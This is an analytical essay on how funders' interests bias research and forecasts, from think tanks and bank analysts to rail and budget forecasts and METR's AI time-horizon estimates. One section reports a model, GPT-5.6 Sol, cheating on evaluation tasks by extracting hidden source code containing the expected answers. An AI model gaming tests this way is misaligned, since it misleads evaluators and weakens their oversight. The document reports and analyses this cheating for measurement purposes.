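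A tie can be as weak as one paper that a psychologist wrote with a Google engineer two years ago, even if her new paper is about Twitter. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs of academics who had edited these papers for the journals, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The 49% figure probably undercounts ties, and it doesn't measure influence.

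The ties were concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, but authors with six or more of these papers almost always did. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. This resembles Holman and Bruner's simulated community, in which funded researchers become the most productive and influential. But companies may also seek out researchers who are already prominent, so the pattern doesn't confirm their model.

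Editors had ties too, as did some peer reviewers. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the 49% because most reviewers are anonymous, and the researchers assumed that these reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals publish their names.

The researchers looked for agenda-setting by sorting the papers into five topics based on the earlier work they cited. If companies had no connection with the choice of topic, about half of the papers on each topic should have had ties to them. This was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. There were also nearly twice as many papers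 on sharing misinformation, though each received about half as many citations.

This pattern could arise because companies would rather talk about their users than their products. As examples, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cited in the 2025 article a Facebook study that attributed polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm, and research, funded or assisted by Google, Facebook and Twitter, on labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. But researchers who design warning labels have an obvious reason to work with the companies that could use them, and might have chosen the same topic without their help. The 2026 study can't show whether companies changed researchers' priorities or backed researchers who already shared the companies' priorities, as its authors acknowledge.

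Those authors declare their own interests in unusual detail. Two of the four have attended conferences where Google or Meta paid for their accommodation, and both belong to a research centre that has received money from Microsoft. The four have withheld their data to protect the people in it, so outsiders cannot easily check how they classified each tie.

The other count covers natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers from the field's main conferences and journals and found that 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024.

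The closest equivalent among the social media papers is the 8% with a company employee as an author, not the 49%. Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. Under this rule, a Google engineer who writes about Finnish grammar has a conflict, but a professor with a large Google grant and no Google job does not. They did not compare topics or findings, so the rising share shows more opportunity for influence but not what effect it had. They suggest a more promising study that would compare the same researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help separate selection from real changes in what people study.

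### What nuclear analysts leave unsaid

A topic count can show that few people study a subject but not why they avoid it, which interviewers can ask about. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas describe examining the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that work on nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed think tank analysts and the grant managers who hand out such money.

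The interviewees described several kinds of influence, which differ in who acted first. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* reports some details.

| What interviewees described | Who acted first | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A think tank cancelled a research project because a major funder asked it to | The funder | Overt pressure |
| Under pressure from a funder, a think tank told analysts to write about terrorists instead of "government militarism" | The funder | Overt pressure |
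| A country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons stopped funding a think tank that had questioned deterrence, and the think tank went bankrupt | The funder | Selection, with a warning to everyone else |
| Analysts softened their language or avoided topics that a funder might dislike | The analyst | Anticipation |
| Funders decided which institutes and questions to support | The funder, before any research began | Selection and agenda-setting |

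Overt pressure was rare, but self-censorship was common. Most of the analysts admitted to it according to Egeland and Pelopidas, and nearly all did according to Responsible Statecraft. Every analyst thought it was a serious problem for the field, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders.

Analysts avoided topics more often than they changed their conclusions. The left-wing British newspaper Morning Star reports that one of them told the researchers "you would of course never propose" work that went against a funder's interests or worldview. Comparing published studies would not reveal such avoidance, because an analyst who drops an idea for a paper on disarmament and writes a good one on missile defence leaves only the second paper to compare.

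The grant managers were surprisingly frank about their motives. One, who worked for a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems, was "not that interested" in the research but paid for it to improve the company's brand, and hoped recipients would hesitate to harm its interests. Another said recipients know they may lose their funding next time if they are "very disloyal". A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed country considered funding potential critics a good option for a government that doesn't want a debate. Few studies of funding effects include such candid accounts from funders.

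The analysts are easy to believe too, since they had little to gain by admitting that they hold back. But "most" describes only those who agreed to talk, and unhappy analysts may have been more willing to do so. They may also have been wrong about their reasons. An analyst who avoids discussing disarmament may want to keep her funding, her government contacts or her colleagues' respect, and she may not know which matters most. All 45 think tanks had money from an interested party, so there was no group without such money to compare them with. Most think tanks also don't publish the exact size of donations, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not check whether analysts hold back more when donations are larger.

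Egeland and Pelopidas consider the choice of whom to fund more important than censorship or self-censorship. They say they value and rely on the work of many of the think tanks in their sample, and worry mainly about the makeup of the field. The study ends with harsher advice, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, to treat think tanks that receive large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations". That goes further than the interviews support, since they give good reason to ask what an analyst has left out but not to dismiss what she has written.

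### Arms money and the war in Ukraine

Responsible Statecraft is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against what it regards as an overly militarised US foreign policy. The institute states this aim in *Big Ideas and Big Money*, its guide to think tank funding. In 2023 it published *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, an analysis of the debate over arming Ukraine.

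Quincy could identify the donors of 27 leading US foreign policy think tanks, and 21 of them had received money from the Pentagon or its contractors. It then examined the ten most recent publications on the war from each of the top ten think tanks. It found that think tanks with substantial defence funding often argued for more weapons, while those with little or none were more likely to write about Russian politics, diplomacy or war crimes.

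All of the top ten had some defence funding, so Quincy had to compare them with two that received very little and a few others from further down its list. It quotes many articles but doesn't count how many took each position, so a reader who disagrees with Quincy about Ukraine could suspect it of picking the most hawkish ones. Some of the contrast also has a simpler explanation. Human Rights Watch, one of the think tanks without defence money, exists to document abuses and refuses donations from industries it investigates, so its mission explains both its funding and its choice of subject.

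Quincy also searched three major US newspapers for mentions of these think tanks in connection with military support for Ukraine. Think tanks with defence funding received 1,064 of the 1,247 mentions, about seven times the 147 received by those without it. The remaining 36 went to think tanks that did not disclose their donors.

That ratio mostly reflects the number of defence-funded think tanks. There were 21 of them and six others, so the ratio would have been 3.5 if journalists had cited every think tank equally. The defence-funded ones averaged about 51 mentions each and the others about 25, a twofold difference. Even this difference depends heavily on Human Rights Watch, which accounts for 118 of the second group's 147 mentions. The other five in that group averaged about six each.

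Quincy claims only a correlation between defence funding and support for military solutions. It accepts that analysts may have many other reasons to support Ukraine, including a wish to protect Ukrainians, and says it has not shown that money led any individual scholar to a position they would not otherwise have held. The correlation is equally compatible with self-censorship of the kind the nuclear analysts described and with arms makers giving money to people who already agreed with them.

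### Were the hawks already hawks?

In *What Do Think Tanks Think?* (2022), Hanania and Abrahms tried to find out why think tank analysts tend to favour military force. They emailed a survey to 868 professors of international relations and 823 foreign policy specialists at 20 influential US think tanks. On a standard set of questions about support for the use of force, the analysts scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than the professors. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen analyst would be more hawkish than a randomly chosen professor about 63% of the time.

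Political ideology accounts for part of this gap. Hanania and Abrahms report the gap after adjusting for ideology as 0.27 in one place and 0.35 in another. The difference was large on some questions. For example, 36% of the analysts supported a possible war with Iran, compared with 14% of the professors.

Hanania and Abrahms think that hawks seek out jobs with influence. Analysts rated the importance of affecting policy at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for professors. Professors who had worked for the federal government were also more hawkish than those who had not. Think tanks closer to the US Capitol seemed more hawkish too, but this comparison between institutions was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

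The most relevant result is that Hanania and Abrahms found no tendency for older analysts to be more hawkish than younger ones. If working at a think tank made people more hawkish, we would expect that tendency, so its absence counts somewhat against a slow drift towards what funders want. But the survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed, and age is a rough substitute for years spent at a think tank. New analysts might also adjust within months of arriving, and then young and old would hold similar views.

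The survey also leaves open what role money plays. Hanania and Abrahms tested whether institutions prefer hawks for their expertise and found little support for this, since measures of expertise mostly did not predict hawkish views. They did not test whether donors prefer think tanks that employ hawks. They suggest that hawks may pursue these jobs because they know powerful institutions are more likely to hire them. If so, employers' preferences, and perhaps their donors', still affect which analysts choose to apply.

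Hanania and Abrahms were not neutral observers either. Both held fellowships at foreign policy think tanks, and Hanania's, Defense Priorities, argues for military restraint.

An analyst can be a sincere hawk and still censor herself. She may have supported nuclear deterrence since she was a student, joined a think tank because it shared her view, and then dropped a paper on the cost of a new missile because the missile's maker is a donor. A survey of opinions would record only that she is a hawk. Researchers would have to ask her about the dropped paper, or compare what she proposed to write with what she published, to find it.

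## Scored forecasts from other fields whose authors had an interested paymaster

Researchers can check forecasts against what happened. Interviews can show that analysts hold back to please a funder, and comparisons can show that sponsored and independent studies differ, but neither method shows how close the published conclusions are to the truth. If planners say that a railway will carry 10,000 passengers a day, someone can count the passengers once it opens. If promoters' forecasts are too high far more often than too low, the average signed error will reveal it. Researchers have scored such forecasts in finance, transport, government budgeting and economics.

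### Analysts whose banks had clients to please

Companies pay investment banks large fees to underwrite share offerings, meaning to arrange the sale of new shares to investors. The same banks employ analysts who forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy, hold or sell their shares. A negative report on a client could cost the bank its next fee. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) quotes a Morgan Stanley memo stating that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". It also reports that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts.

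Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied 2,400 US offerings from 1989 to 1994 by companies that were already publicly traded. Where they could, they paired an analyst at the bank leading the offering with one at a bank that had no underwriting tie to the company. Both analysts had assessed the same company at around the same time, so this is a fixed-question comparison.

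| Published before the offering | Pairs | Lead bank's analyst (average) | Unaffiliated analyst (average) | Did they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings this year, relative to share price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% | No |
| Earnings next year, relative to share price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% | No |
| Yearly earnings growth over five years | 467 | 21.29% | 20.73% | Slightly |
| Recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 | Clearly |

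The lead banks' analysts were no more optimistic than unaffiliated analysts about the next two years. Their five-year growth forecasts implied earnings only about 2% higher than the unaffiliated analysts' forecasts did by the end of the period. But they rated 80% of the companies "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% for unaffiliated analysts, and almost never rated any "sell".

Lin and McNichols point out that the two groups differed most where outcomes are hardest to check. A company reports its earnings every year, but a growth forecast takes five years to resolve and a recommendation often has no stated time limit. An analyst therefore risks less by exaggerating in a recommendation than in an earnings forecast. But selection could produce the same pattern. Analysts may agree about next year's earnings but disagree about the distant future, and a company may hire the bank whose analyst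 sincerely expects the most from it.

Investors' reactions suggest that selection isn't the whole explanation. In the year after an offering, a "hold" from the lead bank's analyst lowered the share price by about 2.2 percentage points more over three days than a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst. Investors made no such distinction between "buy" recommendations, as one might expect if companies simply hired optimists. Lin and McNichols infer that the lead banks' analysts were saying "hold" when they meant "sell". Investors did no worse by following these analysts' advice literally than by following unaffiliated analysts.

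Michaely and Womack found worse results for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. They examined 391 such offerings from 1990 and 1991 and the 214 "buy" recommendations that followed. Over the next year, stocks recommended by the underwriter's own analyst returned 5.3 percentage points less than stocks of similar-sized companies, while those recommended by other analysts returned 13.1 points more. Adjusting for company size, timing and industry reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 15.5.

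Differences in skill between banks don't explain the gap, because 12 of 14 banks did better when recommending companies that other banks had underwritten. If each bank had been equally likely to do better on either group, at least 12 would have shown this pattern less than 1% of the time. But selection could still explain the gap. A company tends to hire the bank that values it most highly, so each bank's clients would include many companies that it overrates. Michaely and Womack could not tell from their data whether the bias was strategic or came from selection, so they polled 26 finance professionals, and 23 thought it was strategic, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers had little reason to say so, but their opinions are weak evidence of other people's intentions.

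Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, suggest comparing an analyst's recommendations with the earnings forecasts issued alongside them. A sincere optimist should be too positive in both. An analyst who wants to please a client without losing credibility might exaggerate only the recommendation, which small investors follow more than they follow forecasts. Lin and McNichols' results look more like the second pattern, though a sincere belief in a company's distant future could also explain them.

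### What the 2003 settlement changed

Twelve banks agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with US regulators in 2003 and 2004, after a scandal over analysts who issued positive research to help win business (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). Among other restrictions, the settlement put a communications firewall between analysts and bankers, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *SEC agrees to ease long-standing research analyst restrictions on major banks* (2025).

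*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compares these 12 banks with others from 1998 to 2009, measuring how far each analyst's recommendation differed from the median for the same stock. Larocque (2017), in a summary with the same title, reports that the bias towards clients fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks after the settlement. It remained strong at the other banks, even though new industry-wide rules applied to them too. The remaining bias at the 12 banks came only from analysts hired before the settlement.

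This is some of the best evidence that incentives, and not only selection, caused the bias. Companies could still read analysts' published opinions before choosing a bank, so selection alone would not predict such a large fall. The other banks went through the same stock market crash, so a general loss of optimism can't easily explain the difference. For years, analysts had made forecasts that anyone could score, but their recommendations became more balanced only after regulators punished their employers.

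In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative after the settlement and related rules. In *Analysts' Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023) found that analysts with conflicts of interest were more optimistic before regulation in both the US and the European Union.

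In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions. Its notice, *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), cites a 2015 industry rule on analysts' conflicts of interest. A court granted Morgan Stanley's request later that month, according to a case record from NYU Law (2025). Corwin and colleagues found that earlier industry rules had done little, but their data end in 2009, too early to test the 2015 rule.

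### Railways that needed approval

A city is more likely to get national money for a railway if the forecast shows many passengers. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares forecasts with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, rail traffic averaged 51.4% below forecast. For 84% of rail projects, the forecast was wrong by more than 20%.

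Rail projects also cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast. If a line's benefits are proportional to its number of passengers, these two errors together would reduce a forecast $1.50 in benefits per dollar spent to about 50 cents.

Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and would shrink as methods improved. Rail forecasts were mostly too high, and neither rail nor road forecasts became more accurate over 30 years. The two main explanations left are sincere optimism and deception by promoters who want approval. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked about the errors in rail forecasts, some respondents said forecasters had deliberately slanted their numbers, which suggests that they anticipated what their paymasters wanted or were overtly pressured.

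Optimism can survive for decades too if forecasters don't learn from their mistakes. A planner may forecast passenger numbers for one railway, change jobs and never be asked about the forecast once the line opens. Planners may also take what Kahneman and Lovallo call the "inside view", treating their project as special and ignoring how similar ones turned out. Average errors can't show whether planners were optimistic or dishonest, because a planner who expects 10,000 passengers and one who makes the figure up submit the same forecast.

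Eliasson and Fosgerau proposed a third explanation in 2013, which requires neither deception nor optimism. Suppose planners consider 100 railways that would each carry 10,000 passengers a day. Through honest error, they forecast 15,000 for half of the railways and 5,000 for the other half. The government approves only lines with forecasts above 12,000. Every line it builds will carry a third fewer passengers than forecast, even though the average error across all 100 forecasts is zero. The low forecasts never get scored because nobody builds those railways, much as unpublished trials are missing from the medical literature.

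This is a form of selection, and it probably explains part of the rail shortfall. It could explain all of it only if honest forecasts were so erratic that the approved ones averaged about twice the true figure. Roads need approval too, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues found roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast on average. Selection could still explain the difference between rail and roads if governments rely less on traffic forecasts when they choose roads.

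Whichever explanation is right, counting passengers made the bias measurable but did not make later forecasts more accurate. Flyvbjerg proposes basing each new forecast on the results of similar completed projects. This would help against both deception and optimism because it relies less on the promoter's judgement.

### Budgets that looked balanced

Governments also benefit from optimistic forecasts, which let them promise spending without appearing to run up debt. Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts of economic growth and budget balances with outcomes in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially during booms and at longer horizons. De Rugy's chart of his results, *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, gives the average signed error for budget balances.

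| Forecast horizon | Average over-optimism about the budget balance |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two years | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three years | 1.5% of GDP |

A government that forecast a balanced budget three years ahead would therefore have run a deficit of 1.5% of GDP on average. The bias grows faster than the length of the forecast. If governments overestimated each year's improvement by the same amount, a one-year error of 0.2% would become 0.6% after three years, not 1.5%.

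Longer horizons leave officials more room for wishful thinking, but also more time for an unexpected recession, which makes even honest forecasts look optimistic. Forecasts made three years before a recession miss by more than those made when the economy was already slowing. Recessions don't explain another of Frankel's findings, that countries bound by the euro area's budget rules made even more optimistic forecasts than others. Those governments had an extra reason to predict a small deficit, because doing so let them comply with the rules on paper.

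The officials who prepare the forecasts work for the government that will use them, so the bias probably arises because ministers demand better numbers, officials guess what ministers want, or both. We can't tell which from Frankel's averages. Governments make new forecasts every year and learn the results fairly soon, but this didn't remove the bias. By the time a three-year forecast fails, the minister who benefited from it may have left office.

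Chile tried to take the most important estimates away from politicians. *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011) describes how, from 2000, independent panels of experts estimated the economy's long-run trend and the price of copper over the next ten years. Copper is a major source of income for the Chilean state, so a high price estimate would make more spending look affordable. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overoptimistic, even in booms. The country ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007 and could afford to support its economy in the recession that followed.

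The panels probably helped, but the evidence comes from one country during a period when copper prices rose sharply, which would have made almost any Chilean budget forecast look cautious. A stronger test would compare several countries before and after they introduced independent panels, and include periods when prices fell.

### Economists who wanted to be noticed

In the first three cases, the paymaster wanted a particular answer, but *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) studies employers who mainly want publicity. In its model, economists' pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the attention they attract when they are right. Economists with identical information then make different forecasts, because someone who agrees with everyone else has to share the credit.

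For example, suppose 20 economists agree that there is a 40% chance that growth will be about 3% and a 10% chance that it will be about 1%. Newspapers praise whoever gets it right. If all 20 forecast 3%, each can expect one twentieth of the praise 40% of the time, or 2% of it on average. An economist who switches to 1% gets all the praise 10% of the time, so her expected share is five times larger, even though she thinks her new forecast is less likely to come true.

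Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of US growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly strayed far from it. Forecasters strayed furthest when they worked for the types of employer likely to gain most from publicity. This pattern supports the model but doesn't prove that publicity was the cause, because employers also differ in other ways, such as which economists they hire.

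This resembles anticipation, except that the employer has no preferred number. Some economists stray upwards and others downwards, so their signed errors could average zero. To detect this incentive, researchers have to measure how far forecasts are from the consensus in either direction. Frequent scoring did not stop the economists from straying, since a spectacular success could benefit them more than a good average.

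### What a track record requires

Researchers could detect these patterns because they had many forecasts and didn't have to wait long for outcomes. The rail projects took longest, but there were enough of them to show a bias that large. Detecting a smaller bias takes more outcomes. Suppose the battery analysts' price forecasts are 5% too low on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 15%. It would take about 36 independent outcomes to bring the standard error of the average down to 2.5% (15% divided by the square root of 36). The bias would then be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

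If the analysts forecast the price one quarter ahead, they will have 36 outcomes after nine years. If they instead make one ten-year forecast every year, they will have none for the first decade and will need 45 years to collect 36. Those outcomes won't be independent, because forecasts made in successive years cover nine of the same ten years. Asking more analysts to forecast the same price doesn't add independent outcomes, since one unexpected discovery of lithium could make them all wrong.

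Long-range forecasts resolve slowly, so they produce few outcomes to score. Forecasters can update an AI timeline every month, but the updates add nothing to their track record until the forecast date arrives. Some shorter AI forecasts have already resolved.

Quick resolution also seems to discipline forecasters, but the evidence for this is less clear. One-year budget forecasts have only a small bias, and Lin and McNichols found that the lead banks' analysts were no more optimistic than unaffiliated ones about near-term earnings, though both groups may have been too optimistic. But near-term forecasts also leave less room for disagreement, so their bias might be smaller even if nobody feared being caught. The railway and economist cases show that outcomes do little to discipline forecasters who don't suffer for their errors or who gain more from a rare success than from steady accuracy.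 A forecaster whose prediction resolves in 20 years has even less to fear, because the grant or promotion it helped to win will have come long before.

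## How far an AI forecast can move, and which way each funder might want it to

A funder's interest can tilt an honest forecast only if the evidence supports more than one answer. The evidence for AI forecasts often does, as a short calculation with public data shows. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on software tasks, measures or estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and calculates each model's time horizon from the results. In Time Horizon 1.1, the revised measure that METR (2026) released in January, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released that model on 24 November 2025.

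### One model, three dates

Suppose someone asks when AI will manage a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 320 minutes, the time horizon has to double

log₂(167 × 60 ÷ 320) = log₂(31.3) = 4.97 times.

The forecaster multiplies 4.97 by the doubling time and counts forward from November 2025. But METR gives three doubling times, depending on the year the fitted trend begins.

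| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Date for 16 hours | Date for a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1 October 2026 | late July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | mid-June 2026 | early September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | mid-April 2026 | early February 2027 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date for a working month by almost 18 months. The starting value matters less, at least on the fastest trend, where METR's interval for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) would put that date anywhere from late October 2026 to late April 2027.

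A forecaster could defend either the longest or the shortest window. The longest includes the most models and makes the forecaster less likely to mistake a brief spurt for a lasting change. The shortest leaves out models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which may be poor evidence of how fast today's methods improve. Some people combine the two. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January release, says the recent pace suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical level at which AI outperforms people at most tasks. But it predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets.

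The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, it starts from 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and uses the post-2024 doubling time of 109 days, so it reaches a working month in June 2027 instead of February. METR accepts that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take.

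### Which trend did later models follow?

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at at least 16 hours. That is slightly ahead of the fastest trend and about half a year ahead of the slowest. But the interval was wide, and METR warns in its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

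The comparison also mixes two versions of the calculation. Until March 2026, a bug in METR's software made its fitted curves too shallow and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. Fixing it cut recent values by up to 20%. If the starting value of 320 minutes were 20% lower, the fastest trend would reach 16 hours about a month later and the slowest about two months later, so Mythos would look further ahead of both. The Mythos result favours the fast trend, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single model near the limit of what the test can measure.

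Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much depends on the analysis. Counting forward from Opus 4.5, the slow trend predicts a horizon of about 7 hours for that month and the fast trend 9 or 10. The official figure was 12 hours. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several alternatives:

| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
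| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Someone could report that Opus 4.6 was close to the slow trend if they left out the public tasks, or that it had beaten the fast trend if they kept them. Leaving out public tasks is reasonable because a developer might have trained its model on them, though Anthropic told METR that it had not. Leaving them out changed most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. METR found that estimates based on reasonable choices generally stayed within its published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

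Doubling times may be less sensitive to measurement error than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis doesn't address the choice between a trend since 2019 and one since 2024. It also doesn't test whether METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

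Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to be careful with the shortest window. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, and that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 came from models moving through this easier range. As a rough check using only horizons above 30 minutes, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 nine months later, which is one doubling every 113 days. That doubling time is longer than 88.6 days but still much shorter than 196.5.

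The 2025 part of the trend also rested on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier test, points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range models were then passing through. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon work, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

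### When the result depends on cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
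|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the working month if cheating counts as success, but was 3.9 doublings short if it counts as failure. Closing that gap would take about 11 months on the fast trend and just over two years on the slow one. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems the most sensible, since an employer would not accept an answer obtained by cheating as finished work. But a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so the rule can understate its ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids that problem but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

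OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because METR disclosed this, readers can discount the result, as participants in the survey by Barrios and colleagues did when a company kept a right of review, but they can't tell from the disclosure which of the three figures to use.

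### What counts as reaching the milestone

A forecaster can move a date just as far by defining the milestone differently. On METR's earlier tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Requiring 80% success starts the forecast 3.4 doublings further back. If both horizons grow at the same rate, this delays every milestone by about ten months on the fast trend and 22 months on the slow one.

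The choice of success rate can determine whether a new model shows progress. METR's announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, gives an earlier OpenAI model's 80% horizon as 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore set a record at 50% success but was slightly behind that model at 80%.

The type of work also matters. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire with little background knowledge could do in two hours, not to what an experienced employee could do on a familiar project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

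METR has since broadened its tests. Its latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Someone who defines the milestone as a month of coding will probably expect it sooner than someone who also includes choosing what to research.

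### Faster than when?

Estimates of whether progress is speeding up involve similar choices. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

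The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 on the same company index by including newer, unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, says the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, but Anthropic alone decides whether outsiders see them.

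Anthropic could also redact confidential information from METR's report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement more. According to Zvi, the report still moved many people towards shorter timelines.

Anthropic's own interests at the time were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which rapid progress might help, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down.

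### Which answer would each funder welcome?

A drug company almost always wants its own drug to look effective, but it is harder to say what an AI funder wants. The table lists plausible interests, which are not evidence of how any funder behaves.

| Funder | Why it might welcome a short timeline | Why it might welcome a long one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer raising money | Investors will pay more for a share in a product that will soon do valuable work. | A missed promise makes the next round of fundraising harder. |
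| Developer facing regulation | Urgency could support rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. | Strict rules can wait if dangerous systems are decades away. |
| Safety foundation | Its cause looks urgent to donors and recruits. | Officials may take a moderate forecast more seriously. |
| Investor | It already owns shares in AI companies. | It wants to buy those shares cheaply, or owns businesses that AI might replace. |
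| Government | It wants support for spending to stay ahead of another country. | It wants to avoid alarming voters or passing new laws. |
| Critic of the industry | It is campaigning for a halt to development. | It argues that companies oversell their products. |

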